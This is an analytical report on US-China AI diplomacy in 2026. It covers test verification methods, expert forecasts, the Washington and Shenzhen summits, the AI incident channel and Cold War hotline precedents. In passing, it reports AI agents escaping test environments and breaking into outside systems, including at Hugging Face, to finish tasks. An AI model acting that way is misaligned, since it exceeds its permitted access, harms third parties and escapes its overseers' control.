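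Cold War rivals found ways to share selectively. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A capped API would similarly limit what testers could learn. The comparison with detonation locks is weaker because some AI safety methods also make models more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's training.

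American and Chinese researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, they write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the United States' largest foreign partner in AI safety research.

The paper is a limited guide for late 2026. Its judgments rest on argument rather than experiments, and it does not measure the benefits of cooperation. It also appeared in April 2025, before agents had broken out of their test environments. Those breakouts make shared testing infrastructure look riskier than it did then.

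### Can a lab prove a test result without handing over the model?

Competitors could avoid the problem by supplying the test and having the developer run it. They would then need some assurance that the developer used the right model and reported the true score. Bucknall and colleagues discuss "verifiable audits" for this purpose, and researchers have experimented with a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof.

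In such an audit, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, from which nobody can work out the weights. It would then run the competitors' test and produce a mathematical proof that the answers came from a model with that fingerprint. The competitors could check the proof without seeing the weights. If the developer later published the weights, anyone could compute their fingerprint and confirm that the released model was the one tested. This would suit Chinese open-weight models particularly well. With a closed model, the developer would have to keep proving that customers were getting the model it had tested.

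Creating the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so the method is currently impractical for long tests of the largest models. The developer would also see the questions and could train a model to pass them, so the score could be misleading even if a valid proof showed that it was calculated correctly.

A sealed test environment could also hide the questions. The developer would load the model into a protected computer, the competitors would load their test, and only the results would come out. Bucknall and colleagues report that early experiments suggest this can keep test data private. It would work better for short questions than for hacking tests that need simulated networks, and somebody would still have to read the doubtful answers.

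Both sides would have to trust the hardware and software. A Chinese lab might suspect a backdoor in an American chip, and an American lab might suspect one in a computer located in China. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them. That would help with software, but chips are much harder for outsiders to inspect, and the researchers say secure hardware verification is still at an early stage.

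## Why did experts expect no sweeping deal between Trump and Xi?

Even with better tools for checking compliance, the two governments would have had to agree on what to check. Few experts thought Trump and Xi would do so when they met on September 24, 2026. Most expected them to keep relations stable and perhaps take a small step on AI.

### The forecasts

On the evening of September 15, Ruberry reported that a sweeping AI deal at the meeting was unlikely. The article's summary attributes this forecast to "experts" but doesn't name them or define "sweeping." The article contrasts the forecast with Musk's peer review and Altman's hope of a shared Nobel Prize, so "sweeping" presumably meant commitments on that scale. A promise to keep talking, or a deal on one narrow danger, would not have contradicted the forecast.

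Fortune had published a similar forecast 25 minutes earlier, with named experts. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA, who thought an agreement of any kind was "a long way" off. His forecast was gloomier than Semafor's. He said Xi wanted a serious dialogue about the safety of frontier models, but the two countries had not even agreed on the role of government or on which models to test and how. George Chen of the Asia Group, another advisory firm, told Forlini that the leaders might discuss a promise not to weaponize AI and principles to stop criminals and terrorists from using it against banks or critical infrastructure.

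Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but also unnecessary. She told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that Trump and Xi only had to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Presumably, officials and researchers could then work together with less fear of seeming disloyal.

Shambaugh (2026), in *Low Expectations for the Trump-Xi Summit in Washington*, expected few concrete breakthroughs from the summit as a whole and thought its main result might be to preserve the relative stability achieved in Beijing in May. Kennedy (2026), in *The U.S.-China Summit*, also predicted continued stability and called the meeting's ambitions limited. Goddard (2026), in *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, cited a blunter forecast from a former Trump administration official, who told Politico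 that there was no AI deal to be had and perhaps never would be.

### Trump's case against limits

Trump's own remarks supported the experts' forecast. On September 13, the day after Amodei published his essay, Trump told reporters in Ireland that he worried about losing America's edge over China. He argued that winning the race would itself help to deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but didn't say what kind. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reported that he blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" and said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins".

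The next day Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also argued that China would be the main winner of a slowdown. Around the same time he called Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was speaking on stage and put the call on speaker. Trump told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress, according to Forlini.

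Trump's claim that regulation helps China is a good argument against rules that bind only American labs, but it applies poorly to a deal with Xi, which would aim to slow both countries down together. His wish to stay ahead was the more serious obstacle, because a shared slowdown might not preserve the American lead and would make it harder to extend.

Trump's words also overstate how much freedom he gave the labs. Three months earlier, his administration had taken Anthropic's two strongest models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. He was also partly talking to American voters. In his post, he attacked what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centers, and warned Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose". *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania poll in which 61 percent of Americans, and 54 percent of Republicans,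 opposed a new data center in their community. With congressional elections less than two months away, he had a reason to defend the industry regardless of what he planned to discuss with Xi. His remarks are therefore strong evidence against a public slowdown, but much weaker evidence against a quiet deal on a narrow risk.

### When would two rivals both hold back?

A simple game theory model shows why it matters whether a government wants to win or only fears losing. In the model, each country can either hold back on dangerous AI development or race ahead. The table ranks the four outcomes for one country, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

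| Outcome for a country | If it prefers joint restraint to a lead | If it prefers a lead to joint restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races while its rival holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while its rival races | 1 | 1 |

Two countries that both prefer joint restraint can still end up in a race that neither wants, because each does what it expects the other to do. On a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. If these ranks are treated as amounts, holding back is the better bet when a country thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Reassurance can solve it, such as the statement Sacks suggested, in which both leaders would say that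 AI endangers both countries.

If both countries prefer a lead, each does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. So both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone cannot solve it. Restraint fails even if only one country prefers a lead, because the other will see that its rival is going to race and will race too.

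Inspections can change the result. If the rival quickly notices cheating and starts racing too, the cheater gets 2 instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 it would have had by keeping the deal. In this simple model, the deal holds if the chance of quick detection is above 50%. In reality, the odds needed would depend on how much each country valued a lead, which nobody can measure.

Trump's statements put the United States among the countries that prefer a lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's preference is less clear. He said in April, as quoted in *MAD problem*, that failing to win in AI would mean "game over". His fear of falling behind fits either preference, because that is the worst outcome in both columns. In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), he called the United States an AI superpower with China in second place, and a government that believes it is winning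 has less reason to want a draw.

China's official statements seem to favor joint restraint. Its Foreign Ministry had condemned "vicious competition" in AI, and before the May summit its ambassador, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made the case most clearly, arguing that the harder each country seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become unless they adopt shared guardrails. But it is easy to urge restraint on a rival that is ahead, and neither the ministry nor Xie offered to slow Chinese labs down. Chen told Forlini that Xi regards AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to shift the balance of technological power and will follow his own agenda. If Chen is right, China prefers a lead too, despite its diplomats' statements.

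A government can also want to cooperate on some issues and compete on others. The US and China should both prefer joint restraint on AI-made biological weapons, for example, even if they race on everything else. By this reasoning, the experts were right to treat a sweeping deal as much less likely than a narrow one.

### Mutual suspicion

The two governments also disagreed about the purpose of American restrictions. In May, an analyst quoted in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* (2026) said that one side saw AI as a danger to be contained, while the other saw containment as an attack on a general-purpose technology. The Chinese Communist Party's flagship journal had just accused the West of a "systematic ecosystem blockade".

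Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have left officials wary of any deal that might lock China into second place. Some in China also suspect that requests for safety data are a trick to obtain technical secrets.

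American diplomats, for their part, complain that China uses talks as a political weapon. As *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* recounts, Beijing ended climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. A dispute over Taiwan could end an AI agreement too. A week before the September summit, the administration was still delaying the announcement of a proposed $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

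Even the arguments for talks could add to the suspicion. In July, former American officials said safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument may persuade skeptics in Congress, but it also supports Beijing's fears about safety data.

Distrust does not rule out every agreement, though. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify arms control, including satellite monitoring and on-site inspections. They distrusted each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now, and that distrust was a reason to develop these checks.

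### No agreed way to check

Ways to verify an AI agreement barely existed in September 2026, since the most promising methods were still experimental. Triolo's more basic objection was that inspectors would have nothing to check without agreed rules and tests.

This is a strong reason to doubt a slowdown or a ban on certain kinds of training, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed. It matters much less for an exchange of testing methods or an emergency phone line. If one government stopped sharing information, the other would soon notice and have lost little. The two countries' only earlier statement on AI and nuclear weapons included no provision for inspections.

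### What earlier talks had produced

The American and Chinese governments held their first high-level talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, as President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed the year before. US officials said in advance that the talks would not produce a joint statement or any other "deliverables", according to Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week*.

The United States sent a delegation of technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that because of this mismatch, the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

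In November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander see it as less than an agreement, because each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in control and did not make its policy depend on the other's. They say the governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. If so, the statement shows that the two leaders can say the same thing about AI, but it is not evidence that they will trade concessions.

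No formal talks on AI risks followed for about two years. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to it. MacCarthy and Schonander say the announcement revived interest in government talks.

Before Trump went to Beijing in May, analysts made much the same forecast as they would in September. Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting* reported that they thought China was unlikely to accept significant guardrails on AI. They were right about guardrails, but the summit restarted the talks. China's Foreign Ministry said the two presidents had a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. Bessent said the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", meaning groups such as terrorists and criminal gangs.

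Bessent named the AI talks among the three most important achievements of the summit. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit does not mention AI, though it lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment. A fact sheet written to advertise deals to American workers and farmers would naturally stress exports, but the omission still suggests that the White House did not consider an AI dialogue worth boasting about.

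Unofficial contacts continued over the summer. On August 25, Chinese officials and researchers met representatives of the Asia Society and other American organizations in Beijing, with AI cooperation on the agenda, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). "Track 1.5" meetings fall between formal diplomacy and private exchanges. Participants can test ideas but can't commit their governments to anything.

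### Little time to prepare

Bessent had expected the official talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the May summit, or by about mid-July. On July 22, Reuters reported that they would take place in September, probably just before Xi's visit, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). A week before the summit, ChinaFile still described the timing, participants and agenda as unsettled.

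The talks finally took place in the days before the summit, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Axios reported beforehand that they would also discuss trade, rare earths and other economic issues. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) confirms that the AI talks were part of the eighth round of trade consultations. The negotiators therefore had to divide their attention between AI and other issues. Rare earths, which are metals used in electronics and weapons, were urgent because a one-year truce covering China's export controls on them would run out at the end of October.

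A few days was too little time to negotiate rules for training or testing frontier models. Altman and Amodei had also made their appeals less than two weeks before the summit, so officials had hardly any time to turn them into proposals. But the governments chose this schedule themselves. They had had four months since Beijing, and leaders who badly wanted an AI deal could have started negotiations in June. The lack of time was a real limit by mid-September, but it also suggested that neither leader had made such a deal a priority.

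The choice of negotiators also suggested that a sweeping deal was unlikely. MacCarthy and Schonander had urged both countries to send senior officials and technical experts, to avoid repeating Geneva. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had recommended that the American government work closely with the labs, partly to avoid giving away secrets by accident. Bessent and He had the authority to make a deal, but they worked mainly on trade.

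### Why some agreement still looked likely

Some experts had argued for months that the two countries should seek more limited cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in May that a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic. She recommended cooperating in narrow areas where the risks are clearly shared, such as technical exchanges on testing models and ways to communicate about AI incidents. She also warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

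American experts disagreed about how much to attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted an agreement that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo suggested a mechanism for managing crises, with "red lines" on issues like AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander thought even that was too ambitious for the next round. They wanted technical experts to meet regularly to discuss how to test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions. These exchanges would avoid most of the obstacles to a sweeping deal because neither country would have to trust the other's promises or slow down, but they would do little to restrain a government determined to race.

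The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer strengthened the case for cooperation, because agents that attack whatever systems might help them finish a task could as easily harm a Chinese company as an American one. The labs were also asking for help. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic as supporting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, and its full title adds that readers shouldn't count the two leaders out either. A week later, the Atlantic Council's *What to expect at the Trump-Xi summit in Washington* (2026) named AI safety as one of the few issues likely to decide whether the meeting was a success, which gave both leaders a reason to announce at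 least something small.

The most direct evidence came from Bessent, who would lead the talks with China. On September 16, the day after Semafor's forecast, he told Axios that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" and keep AI from splitting into separate American and Chinese systems. His statement was close to the acknowledgment that Sacks had recommended. It did not contradict Trump's refusal to slow down, and Axios still thought a major breakthrough would be hard to achieve.

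Bessent also said he expected the talks to cover open-weight as well as closed models, which could cause trouble. Researchers have good reason to study the safety of open weights together, but almost all of China's leading models are open. MacCarthy and Schonander had warned in July that Beijing would see any pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its AI industry on the pretext of safety. They also wanted to keep chip controls out of the talks, as did a Chinese expert quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*, who thought that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

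## What did Trump and Xi agree on AI in Washington and Shenzhen?

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. After they met again in November, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. None of the announced results limits how labs train or release their models.

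### The weekend before the summit

Bessent spent part of his talks with He Lifeng on September 19 and 20 trying to create the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges on trade and economic issues "candid, in-depth and constructive". In diplomatic language, "candid" usually means that the negotiators disagreed.

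China's Commerce Ministry described the results on September 24, a few hours before Trump and Xi met. Its spokesman said the negotiators had reached consensus on several points, and the topics he listed included tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. He said only that a first dialogue on AI had taken place, Global Times reported. He did not mention the incident channel, either because the negotiators had not finished it or because they were saving the announcement for the two presidents.

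### The Washington summit

At the White House on September 24, Xi urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). A later Straits Times article, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He had given a similar reason before the summit.

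Trump's officials were meanwhile discussing guardrails with their Chinese counterparts, a contrast that Roytburg (2026) pointed out on the day of the meeting in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The two positions can be reconciled because a dialogue and an emergency channel do not slow any American lab, so Trump could accept both without giving up anything he had promised to protect.

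The White House published its list of results just before midnight on Friday, September 25. About ten hours later, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua released Beijing's list in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each government wrote its own list, and neither is a signed agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both governments, which match closely but differ in three ways.

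| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | An agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

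The dates are compatible because a November meeting would satisfy both texts, though an October meeting would have satisfied only the American one. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a news agency report, took the American date to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, "exchange" could mean either a conversation between the two leaders or a session of officials and experts.

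The difference over whether the dialogue already existed is also small. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, so both governments apparently counted the talks before the summit as the first. But Bessent called the dialogue new in November, and Xinhua reported that the countries were "currently establishing" it. The September texts do not specify who would lead the dialogue, how often it would meet or whether technical experts would attend, so the two delegations could be mismatched again, as they were in Geneva in 2024.

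The stated purpose is the most modest part, because a promise to "exchange views" does not require either government to reach a conclusion, test a model or disclose anything in particular. But they acknowledged in writing that AI carries risks, and they scheduled the next exchange. The White House had left AI out of its fact sheet on the Beijing summit in May, so the September text gave the subject more official attention.

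AI was still a minor item, seventh of eight on the Chinese list, after cooperation against drug trafficking and before the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Below the list, Xinhua added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported this alongside the AI channel. The memorandum could also matter for AI, because officials who detected an attack by an AI agent might not know at first whether a foreign military had ordered it.

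### Did China accept the name "super intelligence"?

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House announced that he signed an executive order to replace the old term on September 29, four days after Xi's visit ended.

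China's statements in English do not support the claim. The September list refers only to AI. On the day of Trump's order, China's Foreign Ministry still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting uses "artificial intelligence" for Xi's words and "super intelligence" for Trump's. Beijing seems willing to let Trump use his term but not to adopt it.

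The White House's use of "super intelligence" could cause confusion. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses humans, so in their sense a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, whose culprits were capable but not superhuman. The White House clearly means AI in general, so the two texts describe the same channel. The ambiguity matters more when American officials report what the leaders discussed. If Trump says that he and Xi talked about super intelligence, they may have discussed machines that surpass humanity or only chatbots.

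### What Beijing wanted next

On October 23, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more than an exchange of views, saying China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He was speaking to John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board, and the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who were in China for a conference on global governance.

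Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails even for his own country, and he was far from offering rules for the whole world. Wang's proposal committed China to little. He was talking to sympathetic visitors rather than negotiators, offered no draft rules, and presented the idea as part of Xi's wider program to reform global governance. His remarks are good evidence that Beijing wanted to be seen as the more cooperative power, but much weaker evidence of which limits it would accept on its own labs.

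Wang also called for AI that serves "common prosperity" as well as common security, which may explain why the dialogue covers benefits along with risks. For China, talks about benefits could include access to American technology, which Washington was about to restrict further.

### Bessent's promise to compare testing methods

On November 10, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides expected to exchange best practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology and for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

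Of the official statements from these months, this came closest to Musk's idea, because it concerned Chinese and American models that were not yet public. But comparing practices requires much less trust than testing a rival's model. An American official could explain how testers check whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, and a Chinese official could do the same, without either side getting access to the other's models. Each country would continue to test its own. Better methods could still help, because outside testers had found weak safeguards in some leading Chinese models.

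Bessent said the two sides "expect" this exchange, so it was still a plan. The incident channel was further along but also seems to have been unfinished. He said the countries had agreed to establish it, but Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists setting it up among what he still expected to happen.

He also warned that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China". *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), the Chinese report on the event, omits this warning and stresses friendship between the leaders. It also replaces "superintelligence" with "artificial intelligence" and does not mention testing before release or the incident channel. A short report on a gala dinner has to omit a lot, but Xinhua's readers would not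 have learned from it that Washington expected to discuss how Chinese labs' models are tested.

### New chip restrictions, three days before the meeting

On Monday, November 16, the US Commerce Department took further steps to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The steps covered chips in data centers outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. A Chinese lab can train a model on chips rented in another country without importing any, so controls on sales to China alone leave a gap, which Amodei had asked Washington in September to close.

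A scandal at Nvidia had made chip policy more sensitive that month. The company's board was investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after The New York Times reported that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's Foreign Ministry called the spying accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that national security had been compromised. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick afterwards disagreed over chip restrictions, although Bessent later played down the disagreement. He said the allegations did not come up when Trump met Xi.

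After the trip, Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips, though it was "probably many years behind". If he is right about the orders, offering more H200s would gain Washington little in a negotiation. Better chips or renewed access to rented ones would be worth more to Beijing, but the administration was withholding both.

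The meeting went ahead despite the restrictions, which the Chinese account does not mention. Xi asked only that the two countries "address each other's concerns" on trade. Some experts had advised the governments before the summit to keep chips out of the AI talks. The leaders did not discuss chips, the main subject of their rivalry, at least in public.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account. Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for stronger cooperation in areas such as farm products, energy and super intelligence.

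Xinhua reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. On AI, it reports only what each leader thought the countries should do, and it does not mention guardrails, military AI or model testing. Claims that the leaders agreed on more come from other sources.

#### Who said "minimum guardrails"?

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. It is unclear whether an official used that phrase and what the guardrails would be. BigGo Finance also reports that Trump said he and Xi shared a strong interest in superintelligence but had not gone into a definition.

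There is some reason to doubt the stronger claim. BigGo Finance wrote that the leaders had also agreed to maintain a trade truce due to expire in January, but Reuters reported two days later that the fate of the tariff truce still seemed to depend on their next meeting. BigGo Finance may have presented topics of discussion as decisions, or "minimum guardrails" may have been a loose description of the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced the next day. Either way, the phrase is poor evidence of a separate safety agreement.

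#### Humans in military decisions

Bessent described that understanding to the television network CNBC on November 20, after returning from Shenzhen, and called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He worded it in three ways during the interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- The technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
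- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The three wordings would allow different things. Suppose a ship's defense system detects a small drone and shoots it down on its own. The first wording forbids this, because no human was involved in a military decision. The other two probably allow it, because destroying one drone is hardly a major operation. The difference matters because armies have strong reasons to automate quick, small decisions like this one.

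"Involved" is also vague. It could mean an officer approves each strike, or that one person watches a hundred drones and can call them back. An officer who has only seconds to approve a computer's recommendation may add little judgment.

The understanding goes beyond Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments affirmed that statement, whereas Bessent is the main source for the new understanding, and Xinhua's account of the meeting contains nothing so specific. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with what Bessent said, although it concerned AI in general. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on November 28 that neither country had explained how the arrangement would work.

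Compliance would be hard to check even if the rule were clearly worded. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but not tell whether a person or a program chose a target, and an army can change its software overnight. The rule is therefore most likely to hold where each military wants to keep humans in charge anyway, for example because its commanders do not trust the machines.

Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he argued that American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. That view is compatible with a promise about who launches a military operation, but it would not be compatible with a promise to slow down.

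### Did the SI Dialogue meet in November?

It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the SI Dialogue in November. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview describes one or names anyone who might have attended. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The presidents discussed AI there, and their conversation could count as the "next exchange" promised in the September texts if those texts are read loosely.

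Nine days before the meeting, Bessent had said he expected an exchange of testing practices, but the same two accounts do not mention one. Such an exchange would require people who test models for a living, so the presidents could not conduct it themselves at a summit. If the only exchange in November was between the leaders, the sharing of testing practices, which is the most useful part of the dialogue, had not yet begun.

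Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the December G20 summit. Reuters listed tariff cuts and the trade truce as the issues left for that meeting and did not mention AI. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

### How observers judged the results

Many reports said the Washington summit achieved little. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) said it had few breakthroughs and was marked "more by pomp than substance", although both governments said it had eased tensions. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each country would tell the other. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credited the meeting with launching the AI dialogue but said it left the hardest questions unresolved, including Taiwan and competition over technology.

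The main reason to take the results seriously is what they might lead to. Analysts told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that AI posed a shared risk to the two countries, even as competition loomed. Trump had said that beating China mattered most, and Berkowitz saw the dialogue as his acknowledgment that the two countries were serious competitors. By October, experts at the Brookings Institution were discussing practical steps for the dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

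The skeptics are right about what the countries had agreed, since the September commitments fit into three sentences and don't require anyone to change a model. The optimists are predicting what later meetings will produce. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, which gave officials unusually frequent deadlines. But the meetings produced only a plan for talks in May, a dialogue and a channel in September, and a vague principle in November. At that pace, detailed rules for testing models would take years.

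### Was the September forecast right?

Semafor had forecast that a sweeping deal was unlikely, and Trump and Xi did not reach one in Washington or Shenzhen. The table compares ideas raised before the September summit with what the governments had announced by early December.

| Idea | Result |
|---|---|
| A shared limit on the risks either country takes with AI (Altman) | None announced |
| Some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities (McGuire) | None announced |
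| A mechanism for managing crises, with "red lines" (Triolo) | Agreement to set up an incident channel, without published red lines |
| Technical exchanges on testing models (Xiao, MacCarthy and Schonander) | Expected by Bessent in November |
| A promise not to weaponize AI (Chen, as a topic the leaders might discuss) | A narrower understanding on human involvement in military decisions, described by Bessent |
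| An acknowledgment that AI poses risks to both countries (Sacks) | A dialogue on "risks and benefits" |

The more ambitious an idea was, the less of it the two governments adopted. They agreed most readily to talk and to warn each other, as one would expect of governments that would rather be ahead in AI than accept joint limits on it.

Some gloomier forecasts were less accurate than Semafor's. Triolo had said that an agreement of any kind was a long way off, but the governments announced the dialogue and the channel ten days later. He was talking about the safety of frontier models, though, and the governments had still announced no agreement on the questions he raised, such as which models to test and how. The former Trump official who told Politico that there was no AI deal to be had was wrong only if an emergency channel counts as a deal.

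Semafor's experts deserve limited credit for their accuracy, because almost nobody was predicting a breakthrough and their forecast was hard to get wrong without a definition of "sweeping". The understanding on military AI comes closest to contradicting the forecast, since a rule that covers every military decision would be sweeping in scope. But as Bessent described it, the understanding had no agreed definition of human involvement and no way to check compliance.

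## How would the incident channel work, and how does it compare with Musk's proposal?

The incident channel would let the American or Chinese government warn the other when something goes seriously wrong with an AI model. As of mid-November 2026, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

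It is unclear how much the two governments had settled. Eight days after the White House announced the agreement, Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The leaders had probably agreed that a channel should exist and left the procedure for later, because in November Bessent still described the channel as something to set up. He may instead have been speaking loosely to Axios. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the channel.

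### How well have earlier hotlines worked?

The best-known precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American staff needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries agreed on a direct link the following June. They chose teleprinters over telephones because written messages are harder to mistranslate and give the reader time to think.

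The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying toward the ship only to investigate. Soviet forces might have seen the planes but could not have seen why they were there. An AI alert would serve a similar purpose, because a government can detect an agent in its networks without knowing whether anyone ordered the attack.

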